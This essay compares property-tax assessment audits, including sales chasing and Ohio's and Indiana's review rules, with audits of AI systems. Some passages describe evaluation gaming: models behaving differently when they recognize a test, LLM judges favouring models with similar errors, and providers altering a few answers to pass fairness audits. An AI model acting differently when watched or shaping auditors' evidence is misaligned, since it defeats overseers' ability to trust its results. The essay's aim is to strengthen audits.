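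The main finding is probably correct, because the officials could be right about the most expensive fifth only if the professionals had overvalued those properties about fourfold. The algorithms' apparent overvaluation of cheap properties is less certain. The researchers used the professional valuations to identify the cheapest fifth, so that group includes some properties that a professional had valued too low. The ratios for those properties would be too high even if the algorithm were perfect. A second professional valuation of a few hundred properties would have shown how large this effect is.

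### What counts as the truth for an AI system

For some AI tasks, the truth becomes known later and hardly anyone can dispute it. A borrower repays a loan or doesn't, and a computer can check every step of a mathematical proof. The auditor can then attribute nearly all of the measured error to the system. But the available records may cover something slightly different from what the system predicts. A score like COMPAS is supposed to predict crime, but the records are of arrests and charges. If the police watch some neighborhoods more closely than others, the errors in those records follow a pattern, and more data will not average them out.

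Where experts supply the answers, as they might for medical images or legal advice, their mistakes limit what an audit can measure. Suppose an expert answers yes-or-no questions correctly 90 percent of the time. A perfect system would agree with her on only 90 percent of them, while a system trained on her answers that copied her mistakes would agree with her on all of them and score higher in the audit. Auditors can reduce this problem by using experts who had no part in training the system and by having two of them answer some of the same questions.

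Developers increasingly use one AI model to judge another's answers, because experts are slow and expensive. Both models may make the same errors, as can happen when an auditor checks an assessor's model with a second valuation model. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of test questions, when two models both answered wrongly, they gave the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time. The more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when different companies had built them, so an auditor can't assume that a judge from another developer will make independent errors.

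Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) found in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* that model judges also give higher scores to models whose mistakes resemble their own. A developer could therefore raise its model's score by choosing a judge that makes similar mistakes, without improving any of the model's answers.

An auditor who has to use a model as judge can include questions with known answers, much as IAAO suggests including recently sold properties among the appraisals. The auditor should count how often the judge accepts the audited model's wrong answers to these questions, as well as measuring the judge's overall accuracy. A judge that is right 90 percent of the time will still approve many of the errors the audit was supposed to find if its mistakes are mostly on questions the audited model also gets wrong.

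## Whether the checked cases stand for the unchecked ones

Even a perfect reference value covers only its own case. In the invented county, 1,000 homes sold and 19,000 did not, and the owners of those 19,000 pay most of the tax. An auditor of a lender's model has a similar problem, because nobody learns whether a rejected applicant would have repaid. Confidence intervals don't correct for the missing data in either audit.

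### When sales can stand for unsold homes

The conditions in IAAO's draft can be reduced to three: the assessor must value sold and unsold homes by the same method, the records on both must be equally good, and the sold homes must be a similar mix to the unsold ones. Some assessors deliberately break the first condition, but any of the three can fail without anyone cheating.

Even when the county runs one model on every home, a very flexible model may learn the quirks of the sales it was fitted to, including chance variation in their prices. It will then value those homes almost perfectly, but be less accurate on the rest. The auditor can avoid this problem by using only sales that closed after the county finalized its values and adjusting their prices for changes in the market.

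County records differ between sold and unsold homes because a sale produces information. When a house goes on the market, the listing shows its new kitchen, and a clerk updates the file. A similar new kitchen next door stays out of the records until that house sells too. These updates improve the county's data but make the sold homes less representative of the unsold ones.

The mix can differ for many reasons. Smith and colleagues note that sales may include too many investment properties and too few homes whose owners have lived there for decades. A low assessment may also help a house sell, because buyers like low tax bills. The sales would then understate the county's typical ratio.

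Suppose the county has 16,000 older homes with an average ratio of 0.85 and 4,000 newer ones with an average of 1.00. If 400 older and 600 newer homes sell, the average ratio of the sales is 0.94, which is within the accepted range, but the average for all homes is 0.88, which is below that range.

The resident can correct this by counting each older sale as 40 homes and each newer one as 6.7, which gives an average of 0.88. Denne (2017), in *Detecting Biased Samples in Assessment*, adds that a newly built house should count only for itself, because there may be no unsold homes like it.

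Smith and colleagues used weighting in 10 counties to check their finding that neighborhood data improves assessments. They weighted each sale by the inverse of the share of single-family homes that sold in its census block group, an area smaller than a tract. The finding mostly held. All but one of the estimates kept the same sign, and 80 percent kept their statistical significance. But weighting assumes that sold and unsold homes within a block group are alike, and it can't account for block groups with no sales.

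### Thin markets in Chicago

Weber and McMillen (2006), in *Valuing Land and Improvements in Thin Markets*, studied areas with few sales. They combined 53,418 Chicago sales from 2001 to 2003 with the assessments of all 416,535 residential properties with up to six units. The sales averaged about 60 per census tract, but 44 of the 878 tracts had none.

Weber and McMillen expected a shortage of sales to make some assessments too high and others too low, because the assessor has fewer comparable homes to work from and owners have less evidence for an appeal. A regression line relating ratios to the number of sales could miss this, since the high and low errors would cancel. Weber and McMillen instead divided the ratios into the lowest quarter, the middle half and the highest quarter, and estimated how the odds of a ratio falling in each group depended on the number of sales.

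In McMillen and Weber's estimates for all properties, every 100 additional sales in a tract reduced the odds of being in the lowest quarter rather than the middle by 37 percent, and the odds of being in the highest quarter by 26 percent. An auditor therefore has the least evidence where the assessments are worst, and a citywide COD based on sales probably makes them look more uniform than they are. In the published version, *Thin Markets and Property Tax Inequities* (2008), they found less evidence that thin markets explain why cheap homes have higher ratios.

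In their 2006 paper, Weber and McMillen also tried to check the unsold homes directly. They used the sales to fit a separate price model for each of 129 neighborhoods, predicted an early-2003 price for every property, and compared the assessments with those predictions. The ratios for all properties had almost the same distribution as the ratios for the sold ones, which suggested that selection mattered little.

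That evidence is weaker than it looks, because the models used recorded features such as floor area and age, and on average explained only 58 percent of the variation in prices within a neighborhood. An unsold house with a leaking roof would get the same predicted price as a sold house in good repair if their recorded features matched. The comparison could show that the unsold homes were larger or older, but not that they were in worse condition.

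### From houses to other property

Even a large, representative sample of houses is a poor guide to other kinds of property. *Evaluating inconsistencies in assessment regressivity across property classes* found that in Cook County records from 2006 to 2022, assessments were only marginally regressive for small residential property but severely regressive for large residential, commercial and industrial property. Owners in the latter three classes were more likely to appeal and to win, and they won larger reductions. Appeals made the regressivity worse for commercial and industrial property.

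When a class has too few sales, officials and researchers still need a figure for it. The Civic Federation's *Estimated Full Value of Real Property in Cook County 2009-2018* uses either the median ratio for the whole county or the level required by county ordinance. This may be reasonable for estimating a tax base. In an audit, using the required level would be circular, because it assumes that the assessor complied.

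IAAO allows auditors to borrow results from a similar category if the assessor valued both the same way. Similarity is hard to judge from outside, even between neighboring places. An article from the Lincoln Institute of Land Policy reports that ratios in suburban DuPage County fell steadily as prices rose and were about equally scattered at every price. In Chicago, scatter was a bigger problem than regressivity.

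The safest remedy is to appraise a random sample of unsold properties, as Texas and Washington already required when Weber and McMillen wrote. This removes the selection problem, but the audit then depends on the appraisals being accurate.

### Outcomes that a decision hides

AI researchers call the same difficulty the selective labels problem. A lender can observe repayment only on the loans it approves, and a court can observe reoffending only among the defendants it releases. The problem is worse than in property tax because the audited system often influences which outcomes can be observed, while a county's assessments have at most a small effect on which homes sell.

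Suppose a lender's model approves 600 of 1,000 applicants, and 30 of those 600 default, a rate of 5 percent. The default rate for all 1,000 would be 3 percent if every rejected applicant would have repaid, and 43 percent if none would have. The lender's records can't narrow that range, no matter how many years of them the auditor collects.

Some errors are also never recorded. If a judge jails a harmless defendant because of a high score, the defendant has no chance to prove the score wrong. A score that people follow closely may therefore look more accurate than it is.

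An auditor can give more weight to approved applicants who resemble the rejected ones, much as the resident gave more weight to older homes. This works only if the records contain everything that affected both the decision and the outcome. If a loan officer turned people down because of something they said in an interview, the approved applicants with the same income and debts are probably better risks than those rejected. Predicting the missing outcomes with a model fitted to the approved loans depends on the same assumption.

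Approving some rejected applicants at random lets the lender estimate how many of the rejected group would default. If the lender approves 40 of the 400 rejected applicants and 8 of them default, the estimated default rate is 20 percent for the rejected group and about 11 percent for all applicants. The sample is small, so the true rate for the rejected group could be anywhere from 9 to 36 percent. The lender also has to accept some bad loans, and few courts would take the similar risk of releasing dangerous defendants at random to test a score.

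In a 2017 paper on the selective labels problem, Lakkaraju and colleagues proposed using differences in leniency between judges instead. Suppose a court assigns cases at random. A lenient judge releases 80 of 100 defendants. A strict judge releases 60 of 100, and 12 of those 60 reoffend. The auditor starts with the lenient judge's 80 and removes the 20 with the highest risk scores. If 8 of the remaining 60 reoffended, the score did better than the strict judge at the same release rate.

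This method requires random assignment of cases to judges and a judge lenient enough to supply the comparison, but no record of what the judges saw. It also assumes that the lenient judge is about as good as the others at identifying defendants who should stay in jail. It provides no information about defendants whom every judge detains.

### Groups inside a good average

A representative sample can still conceal a badly treated group. Suppose 98 percent of homes have ratios that are on average 10 percent away from the median, and the other 2 percent are 40 percent away. Then

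COD = 0.98 × 10 + 0.02 × 40 = 10.6 percent

The county passes easily. In a county of 20,000 homes, the 2 percent are 400 homes. If the county has overvalued all of them, the owner of a $200,000 house in this group pays about $2,800 in tax instead of $2,000. About 20 of the 1,000 sales would come from this group, and an auditor who happened to separate those sales would see the problem at once. But grouping sales by neighborhood would not reveal it if the homes share a certain kind of foundation and are scattered across the county.

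Trying many groupings produces false alarms. Denne tested whether assessments had changed by different percentages for sold and unsold homes in 117 neighborhoods, 81 of which had only five to ten sales. The difference was significant at the usual 5 percent level in 13 neighborhoods, but chance alone would produce about six such results. He then applied a standard correction that ranks the results and requires the strongest to pass a much stricter test. The differences in four neighborhoods remained significant, and in three of those the median change was the same for sold and unsold homes to the nearest percent.

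An auditor who allows for chance in this way will also miss real problems. IAAO wants every neighborhood to be within 5 percent of the overall level, but it tests this by comparing the nearest ends of their confidence intervals. In its own example, the market area has a median of 1.01 and an interval starting at 0.98. A neighborhood with a median of 0.85 passes because its interval reaches 0.94, which is 4 percent below 0.98. Yet its homeowners could be paying 16 percent less tax than owners of equally valuable homes elsewhere in the area.

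### The small-sample loophole

The same rule protects whole counties if they have few sales and uneven assessments. The agency can act only if the whole 90 percent interval is below 0.90. If a county has a true median of 0.85, a COD of 25 percent and 20 sales a year, and its ratios follow a bell curve, the agency could act in about one year in six. A county with the same median, a COD of 8 percent and 2,000 sales would fail every year.

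Very small categories are even less likely to fail. With five sales, practically all of the ratios have to be below 0.90 for the category to fail. IAAO's tables for calculating an interval start at five sales, and it advises agencies to draw no conclusion about a category when they can't calculate one, so a category with four sales can't fail. Small categories are also less likely to fail the test for uniformity. If the limit for the COD is 15 percent, the agency can prove a failure above 15.6 percent with 1,000 sales, but only above 23.1 percent with five.

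The table shows how well IAAO's two remedies would work over five years for counties with 20 sales a year and a COD of 25 percent. The remedies are to lower the confidence level each year and to act after five consecutive failing medians. The table assumes that each year's sales are independent and that a passing median restarts the sequence.

| Rule | Chance of an order if the true median is 0.85 | Chance of an order if it is exactly 0.90 |
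|---|---|---|
| 90 percent confidence every year | 59% | 23% |
| The same, plus action after five failing years | 66% | 24% |
| Confidence lowered each year | 70% | 28% |

Both remedies help only modestly. Most of the gain comes from repeating the ordinary test, which also makes a wrongful order more likely. For a county exactly at the limit, the risk of a wrongful order rises from 5 percent with one test to 23 percent with five.

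According to IAAO, a county that fails five years in a row has a less than 5 percent chance of having complied. This assumes that each year's result is independent, which is doubtful. A county exactly at the limit has a 3 percent chance of five straight failures only if every study uses new sales. But IAAO also recommends drawing sales from several years when samples are small, and says this is often the most practical solution. Consecutive studies would then share many sales, and one unlucky year would affect several results.

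If each study uses two years of sales, the chance of five straight failures for that county rises to 8.5 percent. With three years of sales, it is about 13 percent. An agency using two-year samples would need to require seven straight failures to bring the chance back below 5 percent. It could instead compare only studies that share no sales, but with three-year samples, five such studies would take 15 years.

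Repeating an audit doesn't correct an unrepresentative sample. If the only homes that sell are new ones near the highway, and the county values those correctly, it can undervalue every other home and still pass every year. An agency that can afford it would do better to appraise 50 randomly chosen unsold homes once than to wait five years.

### Failures too rare to sample

In property tax, the agency has to prove that a county failed, so small samples are a problem for the agency. When an AI system could do serious harm, people want proof that it won't fail, so small samples are a problem for the developer instead.

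If a system fails at a rate *p*, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5 percent gives the largest failure rate that a clean record leaves plausible:

p ≈ 3 ÷ n

With 95 percent confidence, 3,000 trials without a failure rule out any failure rate above about one in 1,000. Waymo's study covered 270 million miles. By the same rule, even if a certain kind of crash never happened over that distance, this would rule out only rates above one in 90 million miles. Ruling out a failure rate of one in a million takes about three million trials without a failure, or 4.7 million if one of them fails. At one minute per answer, a person working full time would need about 25 years to check three million answers.

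A failure rate of one in a million matters for a chatbot that has a million conversations a day, because it would mean about one failure a day. The failures may also be concentrated among a small group of users. If a chatbot gives dangerous answers 1 percent of the time in a language that one user in 10,000 speaks, and never in other languages, its overall rate is one in a million.

The trials must also be independent. Suppose a developer tests three million prompts by writing 3,000 and having a computer produce 1,000 variations of each. If the wording hardly affects whether the system fails, the developer has in effect run 3,000 trials and can rule out only failure rates above one in 1,000.

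### Forecasting rare failures from smaller samples

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to learn more from each test prompt by estimating the probability that the model would give a harmful answer to it. An ordinary test records only whether the model gave a harmful answer on a single try, which it almost never does. The highest of these probabilities rises predictably as the number of prompts grows, so a developer can extrapolate to more prompts than it tested.

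As a simplified example, suppose the worst of 100 prompts gets a harmful answer once in 100,000 tries, and the worst of 10,000 prompts does so once in 1,000 tries. If the trend continued, the worst of a million prompts would get a harmful answer about once in 10 tries. Jones and colleagues predicted behaviors, such as helping with dangerous chemicals, across up to 1,000 times as many queries as they had tested.

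Wu and Hilton, in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, studied small models and outputs too rare for ordinary sampling to find. Their better method, importance sampling, searches for inputs that lead to the rare output, then corrects the estimate for having oversampled them. If a search makes dangerous prompts 1,000 times more common than in real use, and 50 of 10,000 tests fail, the estimated real rate is five in a million. Their other method extrapolates from the pattern of the model's internal scores to outputs it almost never gives. Both methods did better than random sampling.

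An outcome auditor can't use any of these methods with only one recorded answer per prompt. Estimating very small probabilities usually requires the scores the model gives to possible answers, and an efficient search may require the model's weights. The forecasts also depend on the test prompts coming from the same population as the real ones. That is plausible for ordinary customers, but someone trying to break the system will look for prompts that don't appear in samples of ordinary use.

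## Whether the audited party can shape what the auditor sees

A sample of sales can be unrepresentative by accident, but an assessor can also skew it deliberately, because assessors often know the sale prices before they finish the year's assessments.

Suppose the invented county values its homes badly, with a median ratio of 1.00 but a COD of 20 percent. Before closing the tax roll, the assessor takes 500 of the 1,000 sold homes and changes each value to match the sale price. Those 500 ratios are now exactly 1.00, while the other 500 are still an average of 20 percent from the median, so

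COD = ½ × 0 + ½ × 20 = 10 percent

The limit is 15, so the county passes. The 19,000 unsold homes keep their old values, so their COD is still 20. This is sales chasing, and the assessor altered only 2.5 percent of the county's homes to do it. An assessor who started with the worst ratios could alter even fewer. If the ratios follow a bell curve, resetting the 100 worst would lower the COD to 14.8.

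Sales chasing can also hide a wrong assessment level. If the county's true median ratio were 0.85, resetting half of the sold homes to their sale prices would move the sample's median to exactly 1.00, because about 38 percent of the ratios would be below 1.00, 12 percent above it and the rest equal to it. The owner of a reset home would then pay about 18 percent more tax than the typical owner of an equally valuable home that had not sold. Indiana Administrative Code's *Sales chasing* discourages the practice because it shifts the tax burden onto recent buyers in this way.

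### Less obvious forms of chasing

Indiana's regulation also covers an assessor who changes a house's recorded features, such as its condition, until the model's value matches the price. A cryptographic proof would not catch this or a clerk's typing error.

A county can also divide itself into too many neighborhoods and adjust each one to its own sales. If each neighborhood has one sale, every ratio becomes 1.00. If each has two, the county can scale all the values in a neighborhood so that its two ratios average 1.00. If the original errors were unrelated to neighborhood, this lowers the COD of the sales from 20 to about 14, and the county passes. But the scaling also adjusts every unsold home by the chance errors in two ratios, which raises the COD of those homes to about 24.

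This can happen unintentionally, for example when an analyst sincerely believes that the small neighborhoods are different markets. Statisticians call the mistake overfitting, and it also happens with very flexible models. IAAO warns that overfitting can have the same practical effect as sales chasing. An auditor who has only the ratios may be able to show that the values fit the known sales too well, but not that anyone meant to cheat.

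### Five ways to detect it

In an appendix to its May 2026 draft, IAAO describes five methods and suggests that assessors and oversight agencies use at least one.

One way to detect sales chasing is to compare changes in value for sold and unsold homes, as the analysts did in Cook County, leaving out homes that owners have altered and values that changed on appeal. IAAO considers sales chasing likely if the difference is statistically significant and greater than 5 percent, such as a 10 percent rise for sold homes and 4 percent for unsold ones. It recommends comparing medians, but this would miss the reset in the example. Half of the sold homes did not change in value, about a quarter went up and about a quarter went down, so their median change is zero, the same as for unsold homes. IAAO also suggests comparing the full distributions, which would reveal the reset because half of the sold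 homes changed in value and none of the unsold homes did.

Comparing the median value per square foot of sold and unsold homes requires only one year's roll. This test has the same weakness, because increases and decreases cancel, and it can also give a false alarm if the homes that sold really are worth more per square foot.

An agency can also build its own valuation model from the sales, use it to predict prices for unsold homes, and calculate ratios from those predictions. IAAO advises having a separate team build the model with different variables. This method could expose the county with a true median of 0.85, because its unsold homes would have much lower ratios than its sold ones. In the original example, both groups have a median of 1.00, so there is no difference in level to find.

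All of these methods need data on unsold homes, but oversight agencies that can't get it can instead count how many ratios are very close to the median. Many appraisers think a COD of 4 percent is unachievable in most markets, and even at that COD, only about 31 percent of normally distributed ratios would be within 2 percent of the median. IAAO therefore treats a share of 32 percent or more as a strong sign of sales chasing or an unrepresentative sample, provided there are at least 30 sales. In the example, the county's share is 53 percent, because half of the ratios are exactly 1.00 and another 3 percent are close to it by chance.

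An assessor can get around this test by moving the assessed value of every sold home halfway to its sale price. A ratio of 1.30 becomes 1.15, a ratio of 0.80 becomes 0.90, and the COD again falls to 10. But only 12.7 percent of the ratios are now within 2 percent of the median, the same share as in an honest county with a COD of 10. IAAO gives lower critical figures for markets where values are harder to estimate. Even if the auditor knew that no assessor could get the COD below 10 in this market, the critical figure would be 13 percent, and the county would still pass.

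The split-sample method works against both tricks. The auditor runs one ratio study on sales the assessor could have known about and another on sales that closed after the last date for changing values. The earlier sales give a COD of 10 and the later ones give 20, however the assessor did the chasing. Even 100 later sales would be enough to show the difference, because their 90 percent confidence interval would run from about 17 to 23, entirely above the limit. IAAO would reject the earlier result and keep the later one.

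The table shows how each method would do in the example, where the county's level is correct.

| Method | Extra data needed | Half of sold homes reset to their prices | All sold homes moved halfway to their prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median change in value | Two years of values for all homes | Missed | Missed |
| Full distribution of changes | Two years of values for all homes | Detected | Detected |
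| Median value per square foot | Values and floor areas for all homes | Missed | Missed |
| Median ratio from an independent model | Values and features for all homes | Missed | Missed |
| Concentration near the median | None | Detected | Missed |
| Split sample | Sales after the roll closes | Detected | Detected |

Once an agency concludes that chasing probably occurred, IAAO recommends later sales as the best basis for a new study. Using later sales from the start would be simpler, but the agency would have to wait for enough homes to sell. An agency that can't wait may use the previous year's values, adjusted for general changes since then. IAAO considers this effective for measuring level but advises caution about uniformity.

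Later sales also have a loophole, because if a house was already for sale when the roll closed, the assessor could have based its value on the listing price. Indiana's regulation warns about listing prices as well as sale prices. An auditor could close the loophole by leaving out houses that were on the market before the roll closed.

### When a COD is too good

A COD below the expected range is a warning sign. IAAO accepts that one can occur where homes are nearly identical and prices are stable, but few markets are like that. Elsewhere, the likely explanations are sales chasing, overfitting, an unrepresentative sample, or an analyst who removed too many outliers.

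Arapahoe County, Colorado, with a COD of 1.91, clearly warrants investigation. If its ratios follow a bell curve, about 60 percent of them are within 2 percent of the median, nearly twice the critical figure. That isn't proof, and IAAO wants further checks before anyone concludes that an assessor has chased sales.

The warning is more useful for finding overfitting or careless sales chasing than a cautious cheat. The assessor in the example stopped at a COD of 10, in the middle of the accepted range for houses. IAAO acknowledges that an acceptable COD doesn't rule out sales chasing.

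### Keeping an appraisal sample secret

An assessor can also manipulate an audit in which an agency pays for appraisals of unsold homes. An assessor who learns which 50 homes are in the sample can pass by correcting only those 50 values. IAAO calls this independent value chasing.

The agency can stop the assessor from correcting only the sampled homes by keeping the list of those homes secret until the assessor's values are final. To lower the sample's expected coefficient of dispersion from 20 to 10, the assessor would then have to correct half of the county's 20,000 homes, chosen at random, which would improve the county's assessments as a whole.

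The list of homes may be hard to keep secret if appraisers have to visit them, since owners talk and local officials notice. If the list gets out, the agency can calculate the ratios from the assessor's values before they were changed, provided it kept a copy. It can also compare the ratios of appraised homes with those of similar homes that sold. A large difference has several possible causes, including inaccurate appraisals, so it is best treated as a reason to look more closely.

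### Who chooses the sales in Ohio

An assessor who controls the list of sales can lower the COD without changing any values. In the county with a COD of 20, leaving out the worst 16 percent of the sales would bring the COD just under 15. Value changes would look normal, and later sales wouldn't reveal the omission if the assessor chose those too.

Ohio recently gave its property assessors, who are called county auditors although they are the audited party here, more control over the list of sales. Since March 20, 2026, the Ohio Revised Code's *Sales assessment ratio studies* (2026) has required the state to base these studies "solely" on a representative sample of sales that the county auditor provides. The state's Department of Taxation previously selected the sales, according to Damon's *H.B. 124 Final Analysis* (2025). If a type of property has too few sales, the county auditor may also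 appraise some properties of that type for the study, and can then supply both the assessed value and the reference value it is compared with.

The bill passed both chambers with no votes against it. Its sponsors argued that county auditors are the local experts and should have the "final say" on sales data, according to the Ohio House of Representatives' *Ohio House Passes Bill to 'Flip the Script' on Property Valuations* (2025). Local knowledge does matter when deciding whether a sale was at arm's length. Someone in the county may know that the buyer was the seller's nephew, but a state official looking at a spreadsheet would not.

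But the county auditor, who knows the sales best, is also the official under audit. The department can ask the state's Board of Tax Appeals to overrule the choice of sales, but it has to find the problem and prove it. The board must decide by the end of the tax year, and until it does, the county auditor's sample determines the values. The sales must also come from the three years before the tax year. A county auditor may therefore know all the prices before setting the values, and the official study can't use the later sales that would expose chasing.

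Ohio could reduce the risk without changing the law again. IAAO advises agencies that rely on local sales lists to track how many sales each assessor reports, since a sudden drop may mean some are missing. The department could also re-examine a sample of the excluded sales, as Colorado's auditors did in Yuma County. Ohio law still requires the state to make other studies of property values, which it may use as guidelines. The state could base one of these studies on sales it chose itself and compare the results.

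### Indiana's review of county studies

Indiana's 92 counties carry out the ratio studies themselves, and the state reviews them. A county can't certify its values until the state has approved its study. By May 14, 2026, the state had received 91 studies and approved 89, according to *Updates and Happenings from the Department of Local Government Finance* (2026).

For values as of January 1, 2026, assessors could use sales from all of 2025. The department explains that assessors set values from local sale prices and may then adjust them to meet the ratio study standards. An assessor who applies the same adjustment to sold and unsold homes isn't chasing sales. But if the same sales are used to set and test the values, a county's overfitted model will look more accurate than it is.

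Indiana's regulation requires the state to monitor sales chasing, but assessors and the department only have to consider using at least one of IAAO's detection methods. If they conclude that chasing has probably distorted a study, the assessor must redo it. The high approval rate may reflect good assessments, but some poor ones could also have passed. Comparing the approved values with sales from 2026 would help show which counties deserved approval.

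### Valuation models that use the listing price

Automated valuation models raise a similar problem when they use a home's listing price. Zillow, a property website, publishes estimates for about 116 million American homes. In July 2025, its median error was 1.83 percent for homes on the market and 7.01 percent for the rest. Firks, in *How Accurate Is a Zestimate?*, quotes figures of 1.78 and 7.20 percent from August 8, 2026. At those rates, the typical error for a $400,000 home is about $7,000 if it's on the market and $29,000 if it isn't.

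Zillow openly attributes the difference to listing data, which are strong predictors of the eventual price. Using those data to predict what a listed home will sell for is fine, but it would be a mistake to judge estimates for unlisted homes by the accuracy of estimates for listed ones. A lender refinancing a mortgage, for example, usually needs the value of a home that isn't for sale. If the lender tests a model on recent sales, using estimates from just before each sale closed, it will probably find an error closer to 2 percent than to 7.

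A blind test would avoid this by recording the model's estimate before the home goes on the market and comparing it with the later sale price. Recording the estimate when the sale closes is too late, because the listing price is available by then and is usually close to the sale price.

Zillow states that its historical estimates never use later information, so a 2019 sale could not directly affect a 2018 estimate. But Zillow sometimes recalculates old estimates with a newer model, so a historical figure may differ from what the website showed at the time. Its developers could also have chosen the newer model partly because it performed well on past sales, in which case those sales would have influenced the estimates indirectly. Zillow reports its own error rates and describes no blind test by an outsider. An auditor who wanted to run one should save the estimates as Zillow publishes them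 instead of downloading the history later.

### Leaked test questions

Language models learn from huge collections of text, which can include the questions and answers of published tests. Suppose a model can answer 60 percent of a test's questions by its own ability, but 30 percent of the questions were in its training data and it has memorized the answers. Its score will be

0.30 × 100 + 0.70 × 60 = 72 percent

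The developer may not have known the questions were there. As with overfitted property values, the score is too high whether or not anyone cheated.

As a remedy, an auditor can write new questions after the developer has finished training the model, much as an assessor's auditor uses sales from after the roll closes. The assessor's auditor has to adjust later sale prices for changes in the market. Similarly, the AI auditor has to compare the difficulty of the new and old questions, because a lower score might only mean that the new test is harder. The auditor can check this by giving both tests to people, or to a model whose training ended before either test existed.

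Models can also behave differently when they recognize a test.

### How Meta cleaned up what regulators searched for

A company can do something close to sales chasing if it knows where a regulator will look. Carrier Management (2025) republished a Reuters investigation, based on internal Meta documents, into scam advertisements on Facebook and Instagram in Japan. Meta feared that the Japanese government would require it to verify every advertiser's identity. It had learned that regulators were checking for scams by searching its Ad Library, a public database of the ads on its platforms.

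Meta's staff identified the keywords and celebrity names that people in Japan used most often to find fraudulent ads. They repeatedly ran the same searches and deleted the ads that looked fraudulent. Within a few months they were finding fewer than 100 a week, and none in the last four days. A leading legislator praised the improvement, and Japan did not impose the verification rule. The documents describe the aim as making problem content "not findable" for regulators, investigators and journalists. Meta added the tactic to a playbook for other countries.

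Meta's spokesperson, Andy Stone, denied that this was misleading. He pointed out that Meta removed the ads from its platforms as well as from the library, and said that user reports of scams had fallen by 50 percent over the past year. The deletions were real, as are the corrections to sold homes when an assessor chases sales, but regulators may draw the wrong conclusion about the ads they didn't search for. The fall in user reports is better evidence because users don't find scams by searching for keywords, but the figure comes from Meta and covers more than the Japanese cleanup.

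Regulators could have used a secret list of search terms and changed it each time. Meta later made this approach harder by rerunning its enforcement checks on every ad that appeared in a new search. Records that Meta doesn't control would be a stronger safeguard. In February 2024, for example, Singapore's police reported that more than 90 percent of the country's social media fraud victims had been scammed through Facebook or Instagram. Cleaning up the Ad Library would lower such a figure only if fewer people lost money.

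### Audits that expect false answers

An AI company can give an auditor different answers from the ones it gives customers. A county assessor can't do the same with property values, because the county taxes owners on the same roll the auditor checks, so changing a value for one changes it for both. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues, 2026) shows that a company may be able to pass a fairness test by changing only a few of the answers it gives the auditor.

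Their test compares the rates at which two groups get a favorable answer and fails the company if the gap is above a set limit. Changing one answer moves the gap by at most 1 divided by the size of the smaller group. To hide an excess gap, the company must therefore change at least this many answers:

changes ≥ excess gap × size of the smaller group

If the auditor asks about 400 people, 200 in each group, and the gap is one percentage point over the limit, the company needs to change only two answers.

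The auditor can try to detect this by including some questions to which she already knows the system's normal answer, perhaps because she asked them earlier as an ordinary customer. If she includes *k* of these, and the company fails to recognize each one with probability *q*, then

chance of detection = 1 − (1 − q × share of answers changed)ᵏ

With five such questions and *q* at 0.8, she has a 2 percent chance of detecting two changes in 400 answers.

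*Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge (2025)* describes another approach, in which the auditor works out in advance what a plausible set of answers would look like. She might train several models of her own on public data. If the company's answers are too far from anything those models would produce, she suspects manipulation. IAAO's independent valuation model serves a similar purpose. According to Godinot and colleagues, their method works only if the company doesn't know exactly what the auditor expects. Otherwise, the company could choose false answers that fit those expectations.

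### Hiding which answers count

Godinot and colleagues instead hide from the company which answers the auditor will use. The company and the auditor agree on a large set of cases, say 2,000. The company answers all of them and commits to its answers, and the auditor secretly picks 400 at random to examine.

She gets those 400 through private information retrieval, a cryptographic method for looking something up without revealing what. In simplified form, she sends an encrypted list with a 1 for the answer she wants and a 0 for every other answer. The company combines this list, which it can't read, with its table of answers and returns an encrypted result that only she can decrypt. Looking up one answer took about 28 milliseconds in a 128-mebibyte database, large enough for about a billion yes-or-no answers, so computing time is not much of an obstacle.

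The company must now make its answers look fair for a sample it can't predict. The main theorem gives a number of changes that would be enough to pass with probability 1 − δ:

changes = (excess gap + √(2 ln(4/δ) ÷ n)) × N

Here *n* is the size of the smaller group in the auditor's sample and *N* is its size in the full set. The square root is a safety margin, because a random sample may look less fair than the full set. If *n* is 200 and *N* is 1,000, a 95 percent chance of passing requires a margin of 21 percentage points. The company would then change 220 of its 2,000 answers, and the same five known questions would have a 37 percent chance of exposing it.

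That comparison makes the method look better than it is, because the theorem gives a sufficient number of changes, not the smallest. A bell-curve approximation suggests that a margin of about 7 points would be enough. The company could then change about 80 answers, with a 15 percent risk of detection. If it accepted an even chance of failing, it could change 10 answers to bring the full set to the limit. Ten in 2,000 is the same share as two in 400, so the risk of detection would still be 2 percent. Hiding the sample therefore mainly deters a company that wants to be confident of passing.

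In their experiments, Godinot and colleagues assumed a company wanted to hide half of its gap. They tried seven combinations of data and protected group, using credit card defaults, COMPAS records and hateful posts. Hiding the sample from the company often roughly doubled the chance of detection. In all seven, the theorem's margin was larger than the permitted gap, so a company could not have met the theorem's condition even by removing its whole gap. Removing the whole gap takes twice as many changes as removing half, which probably explains why the chance of detection roughly doubled.

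The results were poor for small groups. In the data on hateful posts, the smaller group made up 8 percent of the cases, and the chance of detection stayed very low even with 50 known questions. The company needs to make few changes when the group is small, so this audit gives the least protection to small groups, who may most need an audit.

### Which safeguards carry over

Property tax auditors can best keep a county from shaping the evidence by using sales that close after the assessment roll does. By then the county has fixed its values. It can't be sure which homes will sell, and buyers and sellers decide the prices. Ohio's official studies have lost these advantages by using earlier sales from a list that the county chooses.

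Committing to outputs before the truth is known also works well for AI systems that make predictions. A lender could commit to its model's risk scores on the day it makes the loans, and an auditor could compare them with repayments two years later. The commitment has to come before any strong hint of the outcome, as listing prices show. When the answers already exist, as with most test questions, the auditor has to write new questions.

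Hidden samples are harder to adapt to AI audits, because they protect an audit only if the company gives the auditor the same answers as everyone else. A random sample of past decisions is safer than a special set of test cases, provided the records are genuine. An auditor can check some of the records against copies that customers kept, such as loan offers or rejection letters.

Third-party data may matter most where only the company has records. The reviewer of Meta's housing ads could check the company's calculations but had to trust its totals. Police reports and insurance claims could provide a separate count of driverless car crashes, although minor crashes may appear in neither. Hiring is harder to check because the employer holds most of the records, and applicants may not know that software rejected them.
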